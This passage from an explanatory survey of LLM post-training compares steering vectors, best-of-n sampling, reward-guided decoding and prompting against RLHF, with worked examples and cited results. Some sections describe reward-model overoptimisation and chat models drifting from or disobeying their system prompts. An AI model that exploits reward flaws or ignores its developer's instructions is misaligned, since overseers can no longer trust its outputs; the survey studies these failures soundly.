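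The researchers used this method to make a 4-billion-parameter model explain its answers at an expert level on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its expertise score rose from 26.3 to 64.3 and its accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. GRPO with a direct reward for expertise, judged by a language model, reached an expertise score of 30.6 and an accuracy of 63.5%. None of the training runs used human comparisons. The method depends heavily on the vector because the bonus is based on steering strength rather than a judge's assessment of the reply, so a vector that pointed towards jargon would teach the model to use jargon.

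Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, add vectors during SFT instead. For each training prompt, the vector points from the activations for the model's own answer towards those for the reference answer. The better of their two versions beat ordinary SFT in 11 of 12 combinations of Qwen model and dataset. With the smallest model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 59.1% to 64.1%, while random vectors lowered it to 54.8%. Adding the vector again when running the trained model removed the gain. The method helped Llama much less until the researchers chose a different layer.

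### How much of reinforcement learning is steering?

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, a fixed steering vector might achieve much the same result. Meral, Oktay and colleagues tested this directly in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026), using models that generate images and videos by gradually removing noise. They took eight models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning and froze the weights of each one's base version. They then fitted steering vectors that made the base model's outputs resemble the trained model's, without using the reward.

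The vectors were the same for every prompt. The table shows what share of reinforcement learning's reward gain the vectors recovered in five of the eight cases.

| Base model | What the reward measured | Difference in means | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, images | Predicted human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, images | Correctly written text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M, images | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
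| FLUX.1-dev, images | Predicted human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| Wan2.1, videos | Predicted human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |

Across all six image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain. Difference-in-means vectors again did much worse, so their poor results in AxBench probably underestimate what fixed vectors can do.

One set of vectors can help a model write different words in different images because the frozen model still processes each prompt, and the vectors change how it uses that information. When Meral and colleagues stopped the vectors from affecting the text information available to the image, only 20.5% of the gain in correctly written text remained. The same intervention also removed most of the gain from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the two methods work similarly.

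The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the vectors from scratch, with the model's weights frozen. On two rewards, the gains were slightly larger than those from a LoRA adapter with 65 times as many parameters. In a study, 25 raters chose the steered images over those from the ordinary trained models 52% of the time, effectively a tie. The vectors were less successful at reproducing the effect of SFT that had taught a model to draw new people. They recovered 68% to 83% of that gain, and a LoRA adapter of the same size did better.

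These results support the idea that reinforcement learning often redirects abilities a model already has, as Bai and colleagues suspected of RLHF in 2022, but they don't establish it for chatbots. Meral and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning matched or nearly matched full training on mathematics, but those experiments used automatic rewards. All eight image and video models had been trained with policy gradients, so methods such as DPO remain untested.

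Using vectors also doesn't avoid the problems of a flawed or narrow reward. One of the models trained on predicted human preference produced images for the same prompt that were only about half as varied as the base model's, and the fitted vectors reproduced that loss almost exactly.

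## Choosing outputs at inference time and prompting, compared with RLHF

A developer can use a reward model without training a policy on it. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the reference model and picks the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the reference model's weights and activations unchanged. Because best-of-n can use the same reward model as RLHF, comparing the two shows what the reinforcement learning adds.

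### How selection changes the probabilities

Suppose again that the reference model has three possible replies to the career prompt: a vague one with probability 0.7 and reward 0, a decent one with probability 0.2 and reward 1, and an excellent one with probability 0.1 and reward 2. Best-of-4 returns the vague reply only if all four draws are vague, which has probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24. It returns the excellent reply if at least one draw is excellent, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. The remaining 0.42 is the probability that it returns the decent reply.

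Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule:

P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

The table compares best-of-4 with the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty, with β set to 0.85 so that both have the same divergence. The win rate is against the reference model, and a tie counts as half a win.

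| Policy | Vague | Decent | Excellent | Average reward | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.10 | 74.4% | 0.47 nats |
| Best RLHF policy | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 1.15 | 73.4% | 0.47 nats |

RLHF gets higher reward, but best-of-4 wins slightly more often. RLHF's objective depends on how much better one reply is than another, whereas best-of-n uses only their order.

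### Limits on the win rate and the divergence

Real language models rarely write the same long reply twice, which simplifies the general results. If we draw n + 1 replies and give n to best-of-n and one to the reference model, each reply is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

For the divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's replies that score below a given reply. Best-of-n multiplies that reply's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. Under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is

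ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 nats |

Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are upper limits, although researchers had often treated the divergence formula as exact. Best-of-n comes close to these limits when it is unlikely to draw the same reply twice. If a model can give only two replies, each equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate cannot exceed 75%, because the reference model also gives the better reply half the time. A prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" is similar to this case. Published comparisons that use the divergence formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

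These win rates assume that the judge agrees with the reward model that selected the reply. People may disagree with the reward model, so a theoretical win rate of 94% can be much lower in practice.

### Why it rivals a trained policy

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given KL divergence from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where u is the fraction of the original model's replies with a lower reward and c depends on the permitted divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by n uⁿ⁻¹, which has a similar shape. At the same divergence, best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum, and the gap is largest at n = 2.

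*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that best-of-n also solves RLHF's objective, apart from a correction for repeated replies, when the reward is ln u and the KL weight is β = 1/(n − 1). Here u is the probability that a random reply from the original model scores no higher than the given reply. The best policy then weights each reply's original probability by exp((n − 1) ln u), which equals uⁿ⁻¹. Choosing n = 16 is therefore like choosing β = 0.067 with this reward.

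The logarithm makes this reward most sensitive to differences between bad replies. Moving a reply from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF.

Best-of-n also samples from its target distribution exactly, whereas PPO only approaches its target by trial and error. This may be why, in several experiments that Beirami and colleagues cite, best-of-n achieved a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

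### Measured comparisons

Gui and colleagues tested DPO and a related method, IPO, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO changed the model much more than best-of-8 did, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its replies. The estimated KL divergence did not capture much of this change, so two policies with equal estimated divergence can still behave very differently.

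The experiment used the same reward model to relabel the training data, select the replies and judge the results. This favoured best-of-n, because exploiting the reward model's errors could not lower its score. DPO and IPO were also trained offline, and Gui and colleagues leave open whether online training would do better.

Chittepu and colleagues used different models to select replies and to judge them. Best-of-n did worse than Safe RLHF, but it was more helpful than SafeDPO (DPO with a safety term) and about as harmless. Best-of-n can therefore compete with offline preference training, but the evidence that it beats a well-run RLHF policy is weaker when the reward model is imperfect.

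### What the extra replies cost

Suppose RLHF training costs $10,000 and generating a reply costs $0.001. Best-of-16 costs $0.016 per prompt, which is $0.015 more than a single reply from the trained policy. Best-of-16 therefore becomes more expensive overall after about 670,000 prompts (10,000/0.015), which an assistant answering 100,000 prompts a day would reach within a week. Best-of-4 becomes more expensive after about 3.3 million prompts. These figures leave out the cost of scoring the candidates.

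The model can generate the 16 replies in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait 16 times as long. But the application can't start displaying an answer until the reward model has scored all of them.

Another option is to draw replies one at a time until one scores above a threshold. If one reply in 16 passes, this takes 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, the threshold method has a higher win rate than best-of-16 (97% against 94%) but diverges further from the original model (2.77 nats against 1.84). Best-of-31 also reaches 97% and diverges less, by 2.47 nats, but it uses more computation because it takes 31 draws.

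Developers can also train a policy to imitate selection, so that the extra sampling happens only during training and the trained model needs just one draw per prompt. Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on the best of eight responses barely improved their model. Adding a loss that contrasts the best and worst of the eight worked much better.

Sessa and colleagues instead train a policy to imitate best-of-2, then apply best-of-2 to the new policy and repeat. If every round worked perfectly, two rounds would give best-of-4 and ten would give best-of-1,024. On Google's Gemma models, their method achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than standard reinforcement learning. They correctly call it an RLHF algorithm, since it uses a reward model to change a policy's weights.

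### The reward model's errors remain

Gao and colleagues showed in experiments that best-of-n can overoptimise a reward model, just as reinforcement learning can. A small flaw in the reward model can do a lot of damage when n is large. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is worthless but contains a phrase that gives it the highest possible score. Best-of-n returns such a reply whenever it draws one, and drawing one becomes more likely as n grows.

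| n | Chance of returning a worthless reply | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 93% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

The reward model in this example ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw. Finding the best n therefore requires human judgements or some other measure that the reward model's errors don't affect.

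Researchers disagree about whether best-of-n makes good use of an imperfect reward model. In earlier theoretical work, Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal when they measured success by average true reward and the reward model's quality by squared error. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure success by win rate and the reward model's quality by its errors on pairs of replies. These measures are closer to how developers train and test reward models, which learn from comparisons. Under them, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal among methods that can only draw replies and score them. This result gives no guarantee about average reward, however, which matters if a few very bad replies do most of the harm.

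Sriraman and Block also propose a version that doesn't get worse as n grows. It penalises making any reply more than M times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the penalty fully enforced a limit of M = 16 in the example above, the worthless replies would make up at most 1.6% of the output, whatever the value of n.

A simpler remedy is to pick a reply at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be chosen. If the probabilities are proportional to exp(score), replies scoring 0, 1 and 2 have a 9%, 24% and 67% chance of being picked. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. Neither remedy helps when the reward model has learned a mistake that most raters share, such as preferring confident wrong answers, because the mistaken replies are then common.

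### Guiding each token

Best-of-n spends computation on finishing replies that go wrong early. *Reward-guided decoding* adjusts the probabilities as the model writes:

P(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) × exp(w × V),

where V scores the text so far with the candidate token added, and w sets the strength. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.6 to a token that begins a vague suggestion and 0.4 to one that begins a specific suggestion. If V is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, and w is 2, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64.

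With the right V, this would reproduce RLHF's best policy exactly. The right V is

V(text so far) = β ln E[exp(r/β)],

with w = 1/β and the average taken over every way the reference model might finish the reply. Nobody can compute that average, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

Chittepu and colleagues compared three approximations. ARGS scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, which was trained only on finished replies. PARGS trains its reward model on partial replies but assumes that every opening of a preferred reply is better than the matching opening of the rejected one. CD-Q trains a network to predict the final reward, much like the value network in PPO.

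On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the specialised judges rated all three methods less helpful than plain SFT, though more harmless. Safe RLHF, which is based on PPO, and best-of-n both did better overall. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CD-Q was the strongest of the three, but the methods that fine-tune the model still did better. Reward-guided decoding can therefore do worse than both fine-tuning and best-of-n when its scores for unfinished text are inaccurate.

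*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which introduced CD, also describes a compromise in which the model writes several candidates for the next block of text, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. Choosing among four candidates for each block requires about as much generation as best-of-4, but the model can keep a good first paragraph even if a candidate for the second is bad. According to Beirami and colleagues, this method generally matches best-of-n's trade-off between reward and divergence while using an n about ten times smaller.

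### Adding a safety limit

Selecting the most helpful reply can mean selecting a harmful one. Chittepu and colleagues therefore rank replies by

r(x, y) − λ c(x, y),

where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm and λ is the price of harm. Suppose one reply has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.5, and another has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.2. With λ = 0, the first wins. With λ = 0.6, the value the researchers found for their Llama model, the scores are 1.10 and 1.38, so the second wins.

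To find λ, they generate replies to a small set of prompts and look for the smallest value that keeps average harm within the limit. In theory, average harm never rises as λ increases, so a quick binary search is enough. In their best-of-n experiments, average harm exceeded the limit when λ was lower, and replies were less helpful than necessary when it was higher.

A developer can therefore change the safety limit in minutes, whereas Safe RLHF would need another training run. But the limit applies to average harm, so individual replies can still exceed it. Average harm may also exceed the limit if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set. For token-by-token decoding, the same λ is only a rule of thumb.

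### Preferences that no single score can express

Best-of-n also inherits the reward model's inability to represent cyclic preferences. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If the training data contains equal numbers of each comparison, a reward model ranks A first because A has the highest average win rate against the other two replies (its Borda count), at 65%. Best-of-n then returns A whenever it is among the candidates, even though most people prefer C to A.

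Hosseini and colleagues apply the idea behind Nash learning from human feedback without training the policy. They use a preference model's prediction for each pair of candidates to calculate a mixture that no single reply can beat more than half the time. In this example, the mixture gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. When A is compared with this mixture, its advantage over B exactly cancels its disadvantage against C, so it wins half the time.

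With 64 candidates per prompt, the method raised the win rate against reference answers from 44.1% to 68.8% on a dataset of general questions and from 23.9% to 48.8% on a dataset of varied instructions. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from handling circular preferences, since ordinary selection from 64 candidates would also have helped.

On Reddit summaries, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion, and the choice of base model mattered more than the preference model's size. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method inherits the preference model's biases and cannot recover a good reply that the base model almost never writes. They also proved that poor coverage by the base model can do more damage when no single reward describes everyone's preferences.

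### Prompting a base model

Prompting changes the text that the model is continuing, so different continuations become likely. It needs neither a reward model nor extra replies. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested how far prompting could replace post-training. Their method, URIAL, put a short description of a helpful assistant and the same three example exchanges before every question, without changing any weights.

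The researchers first compared base models with their chat versions, token by token. At most positions, both ranked the same token first. The tokens that differed were mainly stylistic, such as those in opening phrases, transitions and safety warnings. On the researchers' own test, in which language models graded the replies, strong base models prompted with URIAL matched or beat versions trained with SFT or RLHF.

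The result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but a later test weakened the claim that prompting can replace post-training. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2024 that URIAL did worse than instruction-tuned models on the established benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, especially when the base model was more capable. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap. The experiment would also be harder to interpret today, because true base models may no longer exist.

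### System prompts and training

Most developers prompt a model that has already been through post-training. They write a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the conversation, to set the assistant's role and rules. This works well for behaviour the model can already produce, as prompting's lead in AxBench suggests.

A system prompt is less dependable over a long or hostile conversation. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues had chatbots talk to each other and found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. Those models are now old, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on realistic system prompts, including cases where a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules, and still found lapses in obedience. Newer reasoning models did better, though unevenly. Fine-tuning on realistic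 examples improved obedience considerably but did not make it reliable.

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) also used training to make prompts more effective, teaching GPT-3.5 to follow a developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users or web pages. The model became harder to manipulate, even with kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. How well a model follows a system prompt therefore depends partly on post-training, so a prompt's success isn't evidence that the developer could have skipped that training.

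### When each method is enough

Prompting is the easiest method to try, and it is often enough when someone can describe the desired behaviour, the model can already produce it, and an occasional lapse does little harm. It also works with commercial models that customers can't modify. Best-of-n works with those models too if the customer has a way to score outputs, but token-by-token guidance needs access to the model's probabilities.

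Selection is worthwhile only if good replies turn up often enough. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give a simple rule. If each draw is good with probability γ, then

n ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

draws are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For a 99% chance, that is 47 draws if one reply in ten is good and 461 if one in a hundred is. The scorer must then recognise the good reply, which becomes harder as the number of bad ones grows. At one in a million, some kind of training is the only practical choice.

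Where both methods could work, fine-tuning may need less data. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compared SFT on good replies with best-of-n in a mathematical analysis of generating bit strings. SFT did better on long replies when the model could learn the correct rule. When it couldn't, which method did better depended on how the model fell short.

Best-of-n suits a service with few prompts and valuable answers, or one whose definition of a good reply changes too often to retrain the model each time. It is also a cheap way to test a reward model before spending money on reinforcement learning. If people dislike the replies that best-of-16 selects, a policy trained to maximise the same score is unlikely to please them. The developer has a good reason to train if people like those replies and the service handles millions of prompts.
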